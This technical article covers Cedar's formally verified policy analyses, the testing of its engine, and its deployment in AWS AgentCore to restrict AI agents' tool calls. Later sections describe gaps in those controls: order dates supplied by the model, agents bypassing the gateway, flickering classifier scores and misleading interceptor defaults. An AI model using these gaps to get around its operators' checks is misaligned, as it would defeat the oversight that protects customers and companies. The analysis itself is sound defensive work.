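- **Reducibility:** if *X* has no unknowns and *E* ≈ *X*, then eval(*e*, *E*) ≈ compile(*e*, *X*). When the compiler has all the data, it computes the same result as Cedar.
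- **Interpretability:** compile(*e*, *X*)[*I*] = compile(*e*, *X*[*I*]). Filling in the unknowns after translation gives the same formula as filling them in before.

Since *X*[*I*] has no unknowns, reducibility applies to it, and interpretability then gives the theorem:

eval(*e*, *E*) ≈ compile(*e*, *X*[*I*]) = compile(*e*, *X*)[*I*].

For the condition `context.refund_amount < 500` with an unknown amount *a*, the compiler produces *a* < 500, which becomes true when 300 is filled in. If the compiler starts with the amount 300, it simplifies 300 < 500 to true itself. Interpretability means that the two routes must agree, and reducibility means that the result is also what Cedar computes.

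In Lean, this final step takes four lines. Proving the two properties takes more work, which SymCert's design splits into small parts. The compiler builds formulas only by calling a small function for each operation. The one for "not", for example, turns true into false, removes a double negation, and otherwise puts "not" in front of its input. Torlak proves both properties once for each of these functions and reuses the results for all the other components.

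The remaining difficulty in comparing *E* with *X* is that an entity store is finite, while the solver's functions are defined for every conceivable entity. Torlak's answer is that a well-formed store already contains everything the policy can look up, so adding unrelated orders or teams cannot change a decision. The infinite version can therefore be treated as one very large store.

### What soundness and completeness promise

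For the "denies all" analysis of a policy *C*, Torlak proves two theorems. Both assume that the solver is correct.

- **Soundness:** if the analysis reports that the property holds, *C* denies every well-formed request and store that *X* represents.
- **Completeness:** if the analysis returns a counterexample, the counterexample is well-formed, *X* represents it, and *C* allows it.

Torlak proves that every well-formed entity store satisfies the hierarchy constraints. Soundness depends on this, because constraints that were too strong could exclude a real store in which the policy allows something. For completeness, the extractor's repair must not change a decision. The proof shows that every rule has the same result before and after the repair, because the repair doesn't change the entities that the rules can reach.

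The theorems therefore cover only properties that depend on what the rules evaluate to. Cedar's documentation states this as a condition for new queries. A query about the data itself, such as whether a category that no rule mentions has a parent, would not meet it, because the repair could delete that parent. Torlak considers the condition mild and writes that all practical policy analyses satisfy it.

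The evidence was weaker in 2024. Cutler and colleagues stated a soundness and completeness theorem for checking whether two conditions are equivalent, and reported a proof on paper, with Lean proofs under way. Torlak, a co-author, later described a narrower proof that covered only the symbolic compiler, for a subset of Cedar, and said there was no method for turning a solver's answer into a finite entity store. Without one, nobody could prove an analysis complete, because completeness requires a counterexample that Cedar would accept.

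The Lean proofs cover the full language, and several programs have checked every step. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, part of a public comparison of proof checkers, lists 36 checkers that were run on the whole Cedar development, an export of 15.9 million lines. Of these, 23 accepted it, including Lean's official checker, although some of the 23 are variants of one another. The other 13 include programs that crashed or ran out of time. A hidden bug in one checker is therefore unlikely to have let a false theorem through.

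### The five verified analyses

Torlak used SymCert to verify five analyses from an AWS service. In the table, *A* and *B* are whole policies, and each property covers every request and entity store that the schema permits.

| Analysis | Property | What the solver looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | *A* denies every request | A request that *A* allows |
| Allows all | *A* allows every request | A request that *A* denies |
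| Implies | *B* allows everything that *A* allows | A request that *A* allows and *B* denies |
| Equivalent | *A* and *B* allow the same requests | A request that only one of them allows |
| Disjoint | *A* and *B* never allow the same request | A request that both allow |

The "denies all" check applies to the two rules for gold customers. Comparing the bulk-discount rules amounts to running "implies" once in each direction.

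"Implies" can express a wide range of requirements because many can be written as Cedar policies. *AutoCedar* (2026), a framework in which a language model writes policies and a verifier checks them, relies on this. For example, the requirement that no refund reaches 500 dollars can be written as a separate policy with a `permit` rule for refunds under 500 dollars.

If the real policy implies this one, it never allows a refund of 500 dollars or more, however many rules it has. A policy that denies everything also satisfies this limit, so the owner needs a second policy that lists what must remain possible, such as refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers. The owner can then check whether this second policy implies the real one. For the two conflicting rules, the check would fail and give a counterexample such as a 50-dollar refund to a gold customer.

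Cedar's tools also offer six analyses of individual rules, and Cedar's documentation says that all eleven analyses are sound and complete. One of the six proves that a rule never raises an error. The others check whether a rule matches every request or none, or compare the sets of requests that two rules match. They are especially useful for `forbid` rules. Cedar's documentation of the interface explains that a policy with only `forbid` rules denies everything, so "denies all" gives no information about it. The check for a rule that never matches would reveal a `forbid` rule that has no effect.

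### What the proofs cost

Torlak took the hours for SymCert itself from detailed time logs, which few verification projects publish.

| Component | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compiler and its formula language | 1,377 | 16,538 | 408 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 411 | 12 |
| Hierarchy enforcer and extractor | 280 | 4,798 | 196 |
| Connection to the solver | 566 | 0 | 47 |
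| Total | 2,239 | 21,747 | 663 |

The total is about 83 eight-hour working days. Excluding the connection to the solver, which has no proof, each line of program needed about 13 lines of proof. The compiler's own rules are only 318 lines. Most of the remaining work on the compiler went into the formula language's 42 operators and the small functions that build formulas.

The five analyses took much less work, with less than an hour and 39 lines to write them and 7 hours and 512 lines to prove them. They build on the 663 hours of earlier work, so these times don't show how long the analyses would take from scratch. All five share one helper function, so most of the proof effort served them all.

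The work of keeping the proofs up to date matters more for a language that is still growing. Torlak reports that adding dates and durations took a developer new to Lean 8 days and 2,537 lines. Adding tags, the key-value pairs in which AWS's refund rules store the customer's tier, took 4 days and 1,261 lines. Adding enumerated entity types, whose members are listed in the schema, took a few minutes and 22 lines, because SymCert already handled actions in the same way. These estimates are rougher than those for SymCert itself, since some come from the dates of code changes.

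### What the proofs take for granted

Several assumptions must hold for the theorems to support the claim in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that the proofs ensure results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production".

One assumption behind Cedar's Lean theorems is that the solver, a widely used open-source program called cvc5, gives correct answers. If cvc5 wrongly reports a violation, running the counterexample through Cedar's engine reveals the mistake. A wrong report that no violation exists is harder to catch, because it comes with no counterexample to run.

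Solvers do have such bugs. *Once4All* (2025) presents a tool that generates test formulas and compares the answers of cvc5 and another solver, Z3. Testing about ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, two of them duplicates. Of these reports, 35 concerned crashes and six concerned "satisfiable" answers with values that did not satisfy the formula. In the other four, the solvers disagreed on whether a formula could be true, and one of those bugs was in cvc5. Most of the bugs existed only in development versions, and none of the paper's examples involves an access policy. A wrong proof about a Cedar policy is therefore unlikely but possible.

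Lean could remove this assumption by rebuilding the solver's reasoning and checking it. According to *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026), this technique does not yet support fixed-width numbers, which Cedar uses to represent all whole numbers. Another option is to build the solver's methods into Lean, but this may make solving slower.

The schema also has to describe the application correctly, because *X* contains only what the schema declares. If the schema marks an attribute as required but the application sometimes leaves it out, a proof does not cover the requests in which it is missing. If the schema allows values that never occur, the analysis can report differences that don't matter in practice. For example, `Long` includes negative numbers, so the solver may produce an order that is minus five days old. If a developer rewrote the 90-day rule to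 also forbid refunds on orders with a negative age, the analysis would report that the policy has changed. The report would be correct by the definition of completeness, even though no such order will ever exist.

Some limits come from the tools. Cedar's command-line program checks one combination of principal type, action and resource type per run, so the user has to run it once for each combination that matters. It also ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks that an application fills in later, and prints a warning when it finds any. Other restrictions don't come from the tools. According to Cedar's *Strongly well-formed ancestor relations*, for example, members of an enumerated type may have only members of enumerated types as ancestors.

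The entity store must also be complete, and the check that a rule never raises an error doesn't detect missing entities. The 90-day rule passes this check because every well-formed store contains the order and its age, but the rule can still fail in production if the application leaves out an order. The check does detect overflow, which can happen even with complete data.

Even when all of this holds, the analysis only compares a policy with a property that someone has stated. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) makes this observation about two decades of research on policy analysis, including Cedar. A tool can supply some general properties for every policy, such as that each rule can apply to some request, or that no `forbid` rule cancels a whole `permit` rule. None of these checks detects a refund limit mistyped as 5000, because the rule still applies to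 some requests and not to others, and nothing cancels it. If the owner has stated the limit of 500 in a separate policy, the "implies" check finds the error. A comparison with the previous version finds it only if that version had the right limit.

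## Tests of the policy engine and analyses of policies in use

Cedar's theorems are about a model written in Lean, but applications use a separate engine written in Rust to decide, for example, whether an agent may refund 300 dollars. No proof shows that the engine matches the model, so the developers use tests to check that it does. *How We Built Cedar* calls this combination of proofs and tests verification-guided development.

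### A model to prove and an engine to run

The Lean model is a program as well as a mathematical definition, so it can decide requests. Its code for combining `permit` and `forbid` rules is only a few lines long, and someone who knows Cedar can check it by reading. The Rust engine must reach the same decisions, but it also contains optimizations, error messages and parsers, which make it far harder to check by reading. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines and the Rust production code had 15,693, including 4,114 for a parser that the model leaves out.

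The developers proved seven properties of the model. Four confirm how rules combine into a decision, for example that a `forbid` rule that applies always leads to a denial. The fifth is that validated rules raise no type errors. The sixth is that the engine can skip rules whose scope cannot match a request and still reach the same decision, and the seventh is that every function finishes.

Most of the proof effort went into the validator. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the validator's soundness proof took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, as part of about six months of work on the model and all its proofs. The first model was written in Dafny, which finds many proofs automatically but worked less well for the validator.

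### Random tests of the Rust engine

In differential random testing, a generator creates a policy, an entity store and a request, and gives them to both the model and the engine. Suppose it produces the two refund rules and a request for a 300-dollar refund on an order 120 days old. The model denies the refund. If the engine allows it, or reports different errors, at least one of the two is wrong, and a developer has to find out which.

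The input generator first creates a schema, then a store that conforms to it, and then rules and requests that use what the schema declares. Purely random inputs would be nearly useless, because most rules would refer to attributes that don't exist, and both versions would report the same error. A second generator allows type errors, so that the error-handling code also runs. The testing tool steers both generators towards code that earlier inputs did not reach. Even so, 35.5 per cent of the conditions in a typical run of the first generator were just `true` or `false`. The developers added another generator, in which these constants made up only 9.7 per cent of the true-or-false expressions.

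*Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (Hietala, 2023) reports about 100 million tests of Cedar a night, and *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) gives the same figure. AWS does not release a version of Cedar until the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

The developers have no model of the parser to compare it with, so they test its properties instead. For example, they print a generated policy as text, parse the text and check that the same policy comes back.

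### Bugs found by proof and by testing

*How We Built Cedar* lists 25 bugs that the developers found and fixed:

| Method | What they checked | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Validator in the model | 4 |
| Differential testing | Engine's decisions against the model | 6 |
| Differential testing | Rust validator against the model | 4 |
| Property testing | Parser returns the policy that was printed | 6 |
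| Property testing | Formatter preserves the policy | 2 |
| Property testing | Validated rules raise no type errors | 3 |

Four of the six disagreements about decisions involved IP addresses. In one, the Rust version accepted octal numbers and the model did not. An address ending in `.010` ends in 8 if read as octal and in 10 if read as decimal, which matters to a rule that admits only certain addresses. The developers traced one of the problems to an outside library and eventually wrote their own address parser. In another case, the model wrongly rejected the valid address `::`.

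Another disagreement between the two implementations led the developers to drop a function from an unreleased version of the language. The function returned the length of a text, but the implementations counted it in different units. A flag emoji, for instance, is eight bytes, two code points or one visible character.

None of the six involved how `permit` and `forbid` rules combine, and a separate test with several rules per policy found no bugs. That part of the engine is small and simple, which makes this result less surprising.

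While proving that the validator always finishes, the developers found inputs on which it ran forever. Random testing had missed these inputs because it was very unlikely to generate them. Hietala notes that testing did find one of the bugs exposed by proof, but months later.

Newer totals are hard to find. In the poster *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, Shah (2024) counts 25 bugs from testing and four from failed proofs. The paper's total for both methods is also 25, so the poster may have counted four bugs twice. In April 2026, Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, still cited "at least 21" bugs found by testing. We can therefore learn little from the count about features added later, such as dates.

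The tests also took a lot of work to build. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the first working generator took about six months and 5,400 lines of code, and that developers have changed it 152 times since. To try to avoid this work, Ng and colleagues had a language model restate Cedar's validator as 159 logical relations, from which a tool derived new generators. They then proved that these generators can produce every valid policy and no invalid ones.

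### What random testing leaves open

*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. Three occurred only on inputs that the generators never produced. One of these was an error in the engine's `in` operation, which decides whether an agent belongs to a team. The developers fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source. Three more involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators were designed not to produce, and the last three were in functions that no test called.

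For the rare inputs, a simple calculation shows the difficulty. If each test has probability *p* of triggering a bug, and the tests are independent, the chance that *N* tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

If each of 100 million nightly tests has a probability *p* = 10^−10 of triggering the bug, the chance of missing it is 99 per cent in one night but only about 3 per cent over a year. If *p* = 10^−12, the chance of missing it over a year is still 96 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because tests guided towards new code are not independent.

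The probability of finding a bug depends on the generator as well as the bug. Ng and colleagues describe a generator of whole numbers that returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. It can produce every number, but it exceeds 30 only about once in two billion tries. At 100 million tries a night, a bug that only numbers above 30 trigger would turn up about once in three weeks. An attacker who controls the text an agent reads, and knows which amount triggers the bug, can trigger it with one request.

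A proof that the Rust code agrees with the model would cover every input to the code it describes, so it would have ruled out the error in the `in` operator. To cover the malformed policies, someone would first have to specify how the parser should handle them, and the untested functions would need their own theorems.

In 2024 the developers judged that tools for verifying Rust code could not handle enough of the language or its standard library. They also considered running the Lean model itself, which Lean can compile to C, but expected the compiled code to be hard to debug and maintain.

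The case against verifying Rust code directly has since weakened. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs for Rust solutions to all 1,007 problems in a competitive-programming benchmark, with AI agents doing part of the proving. However, a production engine and its libraries contain much more code to verify than these solutions.

Another AWS team wrote a new authorization engine in Dafny, proved it correct and compiled it to Java. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, the team still compared the engine with actual behaviour on 10^15 production samples, because proving the engine correct does not rule out errors in the specification. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, with a proof that the two correspond, but for a narrower language than Cedar.

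Even a complete proof of the Rust engine would not cover the code around it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes a flaw in Cedar's Java library that could let an attacker inject policy text, and GitLab's *CedarJava has type confusion vulnerability* describes another where data passes from Java to Rust.

Cedar also has a separate engine written in Go, which Käldström says became feasible because developers could check it against Cedar's saved tests. The security company Aikido (2026) found that versions before 1.4.1 applied time-zone offsets backwards. Noon at an offset of +05:00 is 07:00 UTC, but the faulty code would convert it to 17:00 UTC. A 90-day limit based on such times could be off by ten hours.

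### Eight example applications

The analyses described so far check one policy at a time, and their value depends on how often real policies contain mistakes. Torlak offers a little evidence on this. A demonstration tool built on SymCert, whose analyses Torlak proved sound and complete, examined all eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. It checked whether any rule always or never applies, whether one rule covers everything another does, and whether two rules are equivalent. It ran these checks for each combination of principal type, action and resource type.

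| Application | Rules | Queries | Median time to generate (ms) | Median time to solve (ms) | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 448 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GitHub | 9 | 224 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HotelChains | 6 | 198 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 318 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 117 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 7 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 195 | 0 | 24 | 2 |

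The tool ran 1,527 queries in about 23 seconds on an ordinary four-core computer. The median query took the solver between 23 and 37 milliseconds in four of the eight applications, and less than a millisecond in the other four.

The findings were cases of shadowing and redundancy. A `permit` rule is shadowed if another `permit` rule already allows everything it allows. Suppose one rule lets trainees refund up to 100 dollars, and another lets the whole support team, trainees included, refund up to 500. The first rule has no effect, so if its author meant to limit trainees to 100 dollars, the policy is wrong.

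Two rules are redundant if they match exactly the same requests, as `refund_amount < 500` and `refund_amount <= 499` do when amounts are in whole dollars. Redundancy does no harm until someone deletes one rule to withdraw the permission and the other still grants it.

Cedar's own developers published the eight showcase applications, yet three contained such rules. Still, Torlak calls the findings potential mistakes, and the sample is small, with 57 rules across the eight applications and at most 15 in any one. Because the tool compares rules in pairs, larger policies could take much longer to check. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs and 1,000 rules form 499,500, although many pairs may concern different actions and need no query.

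AWS developers later rewrote SymCert and the analyses in Rust for a production service, and they test that version daily against the Lean original. The proofs therefore support the production analyser indirectly, as they do the production engine.

### Margrave, Zelkova and the meaning of an alarm

Analysers for access policies are older than Cedar. In 2005, Fisler and colleagues presented Margrave, which could check an XACML policy against a stated property and work out how an edit changed the policy's decisions. Cedar's tools also do both. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* describes a related method by Hughes and Bultan, which translates XACML policies into true-or-false formulas and checks whether one policy allows everything another does. These analyses did not cover the software that enforced the policies.

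AWS brought this kind of analysis into everyday use with Zelkova, which runs about a billion times a day to answer questions about who has access to a customer's cloud resources. Its translation of IAM policies is sound but not complete, and Torlak points out that, unlike SymCert, it is not formally verified.

Suppose a company uses a sound but incomplete analyser to check whether outsiders can read a certain storage folder. If the result is no, the company can stop looking. If the result is yes, an outsider may really have access, or the analyser may have found a combination of values that no request can have, so someone has to read the policy to work out which.

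How much this matters depends on how often false alarms occur, and Torlak gives no rate for Zelkova. Suppose 1 per cent of a million policies expose data. A sound analyser raises an alarm for all 10,000. If it also raises one for 2 per cent of the safe policies, it adds 19,800 false alarms, and about two out of three alarms are wrong. If a system blocks every policy that triggers an alarm, nobody has to judge the alarms, but customers whose safe policies are blocked have to rewrite them.

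When a complete analysis such as Cedar's raises an alarm, it includes a request and an entity store that the user can run through the engine. Running them shows whether the policy allows the request, so the user only has to decide whether the application could ever hold that data and whether anyone would object if it did.

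## A deployed example: Cedar policies at Amazon's agent gateway

AWS runs both Cedar's engine and its analyser in a commercial service for AI agents called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A preview began on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025), and the full release followed in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A customer writes a set of rules, which AWS calls a policy engine, and attaches it to a gateway. The gateway then uses Cedar to allow or deny each tool call.

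### One refund through the gateway

Suppose a customer called Maria is chatting with a support agent and wants 300 dollars back. The company's rule lets gold customers have refunds under 500 dollars. In AgentCore it would look like this, with the gateway's identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
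) when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

When Maria logs in, the company's login service issues a signed token containing her identifier and some facts about her, including her tier. The agent sends this token with every tool call. When the model calls the refund tool with the amount 300, the gateway checks the token and assembles a Cedar request. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the identifier in the token becomes the principal, the other facts become tags on the principal, the tool becomes the action and the tool's arguments become `context.input`. If Cedar allows the request, the gateway forwards the call to the tool. Otherwise the agent gets an error and the tool never receives the call.

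| What Cedar receives | Value here | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria's identifier | Signed token |
| Tag `customer_tier` | "Gold" | Signed token |
| Action | The refund tool | The model's choice |
| `context.input.amount` | 300 | The model |
| Resource | The gateway | The customer's AWS setup |
| `context.system.now` | The current time | AWS |

A rule can also compare a value from the token with one supplied by the model. If the refund tool takes a customer's identifier as an argument, the rule can require `context.input.customer_id == principal.id`, which stops a misled model from sending Maria's refund to somebody else. This works only if the token belongs to the customer. It doesn't work if a clerk uses the agent to serve many customers, because the token then identifies the clerk.

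The principal in this setup is a person, so Cedar cannot distinguish between two agents working for Maria unless the token names the agent. A gateway can use AWS's own identities instead, but these carry no tags, so a rule could not check Maria's tier.

AWS's version of the 90-day rule depends on a date supplied by the model, which is easy to miss. The rule forbids a refund when `context.input.orderDate` plus 90 days is earlier than `context.system.now`. AWS supplies the current time, but the model supplies the order date as an argument of the tool call. If the model gives yesterday's date for a 120-day-old order, the rule doesn't block the refund, and only the refund tool can still catch the mistake. In ordinary Cedar, the rule could read the date from the entity store. AgentCore customers can't define their own entity types, so they have no `Order` entity to hold the date.

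### A schema made from tool descriptions

AWS generates the Cedar schema from the MCP server's existing descriptions of each tool's parameters and their types, so nobody has to write it by hand. Text becomes `String`, an integer becomes `Long`, a true-or-false value becomes `Bool` and any other number becomes `Decimal`. The types chosen by the tool's programmer therefore affect how the policy is written. If the refund tool declares its amount as an integer, `amount < 500` is valid. If it declares a general number, to allow for cents, the policy author has to write `amount.lessThan(decimal("500.0"))`, because Cedar's `<` does not work on decimals.

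With this schema, the validator can reject a rule that names a tool the gateway doesn't have or a parameter the tool doesn't take. But the schema contains only what the server's developers declared. If one refund tool uses dollars and another uses cents, both can declare an integer called `amount` and get identical schemas. A rule that limits `amount` to 500 then passes validation for both tools, but caps refunds at 500 dollars for the first and 5 dollars for the second.

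### Checks when someone adds a policy

Customers can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English. If they use English, a language model drafts the rules, the validator checks them against the schema, and Cedar's analyser looks for faults such as a condition that can never be true. Its findings guide the corrections. These checks catch logical errors, but experiments are needed to measure how often the resulting rules match the request.

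AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the service also validates a new rule against the schemas of all attached gateways and analyses it together with all the rules already in the policy engine. This analysis would reveal the pair of rules that blocked every refund for gold customers, even if two people had written them months apart.

The customer decides whether a finding blocks a rule. In the mode `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` the service rejects the rule, and in `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` it accepts the rule anyway. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* starts from a rule that permits every tool call and then adds `forbid` rules for the exceptions. The analyser treats a rule that permits everything as a fault, so a customer who follows this pattern may well choose to ignore all findings, including the useful ones.

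The pattern also relies entirely on the `forbid` rules to restrict access. In AWS's security tutorial, an insurance company wants to keep policyholders from seeing summary statistics about claims. The `forbid` rule applies when the token has a group tag and the tag contains "policyholders". If a token arrives without a group tag, the condition is false, the general `permit` rule applies, and the user gets the summary. The guard that checks for the tag is misplaced, as it was in the 90-day rule.

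AWS also argues that auditors without a technical background can read Cedar rules. That may be right, but the tutorial itself gets this rule backwards, describing it as giving access only to policyholders. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* makes a smaller mistake. It states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule below has `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The validator and the general checks don't detect this error, just as they don't detect the limit mistyped as 5000.

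Customers can try out rules before enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the service evaluates a rule on real traffic and counts how many decisions it would have changed, without changing any. The same setting exists for a whole policy engine. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a test with this setting on, in which a 2,000-dollar refund went through although the policy should deny it. A proof about the policy would still have been valid, because it doesn't cover whether the gateway enforces the policy. An auditor therefore needs to see the gateway's settings as well as the rules.

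### Hiding tools that the policy would always deny

Before an agent calls any tool, it requests a list of tools from the gateway. The gateway omits any that the policy would deny in every case. It identifies these by partial evaluation, which evaluates the rules using the values already known and leaves the parts that depend on unknown values unresolved.

At this point the gateway has the user's token but no arguments. For a silver customer, the test `== "Gold"` is false, so the refund rule cannot apply whatever the amount, and the gateway removes the tool from the list. For Maria, the conditions about her tier are true, which leaves only `context.input.amount < 500`. Its result depends on the amount, which is not yet known, so the tool stays on the list.

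Partial evaluation is weaker than a solver. With the two conflicting rules for gold customers, Maria's leftover rules would permit refunds under 100 dollars and forbid refunds under 500. A solver can prove that together these rules never allow a refund. Partial evaluation only simplifies each rule, so the useless refund tool would probably stay on the list.

An agent can try to call a tool that isn't on its list, since a model can guess a name or find one in an attacker's email. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it claims that an agent "can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists". Such a call still fails because Cedar checks every call. The shorter tool list mostly reduces the number of pointless attempts the model makes.

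### Code that rewrites the request before Cedar judges it

Cedar cannot look anything up, so AWS lets customers attach interceptors, which are small programs that run before or after a tool call. The request interceptor runs before Cedar. In another part of the insurance example, users in the European Union may see summaries but not individual claims. The token doesn't include the user's location, so an interceptor finds it in a database and writes it into the tool's arguments, and a Cedar rule then tests it as `context.input.geography`.

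Cedar evaluates the version of the agent's request that the interceptor produces, and the gateway sends that same version to the tool. A proof that no refund of 500 dollars or more gets through therefore still holds for what the tool receives. The proof no longer applies directly to the agent's original request, and it assumes that the added location is correct.

In AWS's sample code, the interceptor sets a user's location to "UNKNOWN" if the user is missing from the table. A rule that forbids only "EU" would then let a European user read individual claims. No analysis of the policy would find a fault, because the policy does what it should for a user whose location is "UNKNOWN". The code correctly overwrites the location every time, so a value that the model has made up never reaches Cedar.

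The current documentation confirms that interceptors have this power. AWS's *Types of interceptors* adds that an interceptor can return a finished response, which the gateway passes back immediately without calling the tool. An interceptor could therefore contact the payment company directly, pay out refunds that no Cedar rule had checked, and then return such a response. By Anderson's standard, interceptors are part of the reference monitor and should be small enough to analyse completely, but in practice they are ordinary programs with access to databases and credentials.

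Putting the lookup in the tool instead would make it no easier to verify. The interceptor at least keeps the final comparison in a rule that people can read, and AWS logs each decision automatically.

### Rules that depend on a classifier's score

Since June 2026, a rule can also depend on the content of a message. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced conditions that use its content classifiers, models that score text for violence, prompt injection, personal data and the like. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes the underlying service as detection only. The service returns a score, and the customer chooses the threshold.

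One of AWS's examples forbids a request whose score for violence is above 0.7. Let *s* be the score, and suppose another rule permits everything else. The policy then allows a request exactly when

*s* ≤ 0.7.

A solver could treat the score *s* as one more unknown and prove that no request with a score of 0.8 gets through. But the policy's owner wants to stop threats, and a model assigns the scores. Cedar can't prove anything about that model, including whether it will give a threat a score of 0.8.

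An outside test, reported in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026), used such a rule with the default threshold of 0.2. The gateway blocked an English death threat every time. It blocked a Japanese threat to beat someone up in only three of four tries, although the text was identical each time. Jinno suspects that the score wavered around the threshold. Four tries are far too few to estimate a rate, but if each attempt had a one in four chance of getting through, an attacker who sent the message four times would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cedar is still deterministic in that the same score always gives the same decision, but the same request can get different decisions.

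AWS recommends choosing the threshold by collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic and comparing them with labelled examples. This is sensible, but it tests the threshold only against attacks people have already tried.

The gateway also handles errors differently from plain Cedar, which skips a `forbid` rule if evaluating it causes an error. When Jinno wrote one classifier rule to cover two model providers, the gateway could not evaluate it for one of them and refused every request to that provider, including harmless ones. Checks on responses, which the gateway can withhold after an action has finished, also behaved unexpectedly. With such a check in place, streamed text arrived all at once after about ten seconds, or not at all, and deleting the rule did not restore the old behaviour.

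According to its *Policy authoring guide*, AWS now has customers write policies in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar in which every Cedar rule remains valid. Dogwood adds these classifier conditions, along with temporal conditions, which refer to what the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a set of rules that uses temporal conditions can no longer go through Cedar's formal analysis. An auditor therefore has to check which conditions an AgentCore policy uses to know whether anyone can prove things about it.

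### The argument for a single checkpoint

Instructions to the model are not a reliable safeguard because of prompt injection, so AWS compares the gateway with other ways of restraining an agent. A fixed workflow removes the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and it is still vulnerable wherever it uses the model's output. If people have to approve every step, they tire and start approving everything. AWS concedes that checks in each tool's code are more robust, but they end up scattered across many programs, where nobody can review them together. With a gateway, reviewers have one set of rules to read and one log of decisions.

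The last comparison is about administration more than security. A limit inside the refund tool applies to every caller, including one that bypasses the gateway. AWS's insurance example keeps a similar check in the database, which filters rows and columns according to the user's permissions, so even a very broad query that the gateway has allowed returns only what that user may see.

AWS states that the gateway enforces policies only on tool traffic routed through it. The interceptor tutorial is less carefully worded and recommends policies to anyone who needs a boundary that the agent cannot bypass. The agent cannot bypass the policies only if it has no other route, such as a script that sends the refund straight to the payment company. The operator has to close such routes separately, for example by keeping credentials away from the agent and configuring the tools to reject calls that don't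 come from the gateway. Researchers have begun to measure how much gateways miss in practice.

Nearly everything known about the service comes from AWS, including the claim that Cedar's part of each decision takes under a millisecond. The two outside tests used a handful of requests each, and neither tester tried to get around the gateway. The tests confirm that a gateway set to enforce its rules blocks what they forbid in simple cases. Jinno also found that rules using one form of classifier condition from the official documentation could not be created.

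### Other products that use Cedar for agents

Several products put Cedar closer to the machine, where it can judge actions that never become tool calls.

| Product | Where the check sits | What its rules can judge |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Gateway | Tool calls and their arguments |
| Leash (StrongDM) | Operating system and web proxy | Files, processes, connections, web requests, MCP calls |
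| Rex (AWS) | Library that scripts have to use | Opening files, network calls, signals to processes |
| Agentic Data Plane (Redpanda) | The platform's handling of requests | Who may use or change an agent or other resource |

Leash is an open-source program from StrongDM, an access-control vendor, that runs an agent in an isolated environment. According to StrongDM's *Agent Security Charter*, hooks in the Linux kernel intercept file operations, new processes and network connections without changes to the agent. A proxy also decrypts the agent's web traffic so that rules can apply to individual requests and MCP calls. On this description, Leash could stop a script that bypasses AgentCore's gateway and calls the payment company directly. But it cannot monitor what a remote tool does after receiving a permitted call, because that happens outside the isolated environment.

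Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* reports that agents' scripts for AWS's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, must be written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. A script can open a file only through Rex's library, which first checks the request with Cedar. The script therefore can't act unmonitored, but Rex doesn't control programs that the agent starts outside it. Leash, by contrast, monitors whatever the agent runs. AWS has since announced Strands Box, which it describes as sandboxes for agents with Dogwood as their policy language.

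Redpanda, a data-streaming company, uses Cedar differently. Its *Manage Access Policies* includes examples that deny a group of people access to agents in production and let only a resource's creator modify it. Rules like these control who may use an agent, but they would not cap a refund.

Tigera, a network-security company, advocates enforcing Cedar policies at both the gateway and the kernel. Its *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* points out that a gateway cannot stop a compromised agent from reading credential files, and that a kernel has no information about who delegated what to whom. The company argues that with Cedar at both layers, "the policy you wrote is the policy that gets ...", whereas rules written in a separate language for each layer will drift apart.

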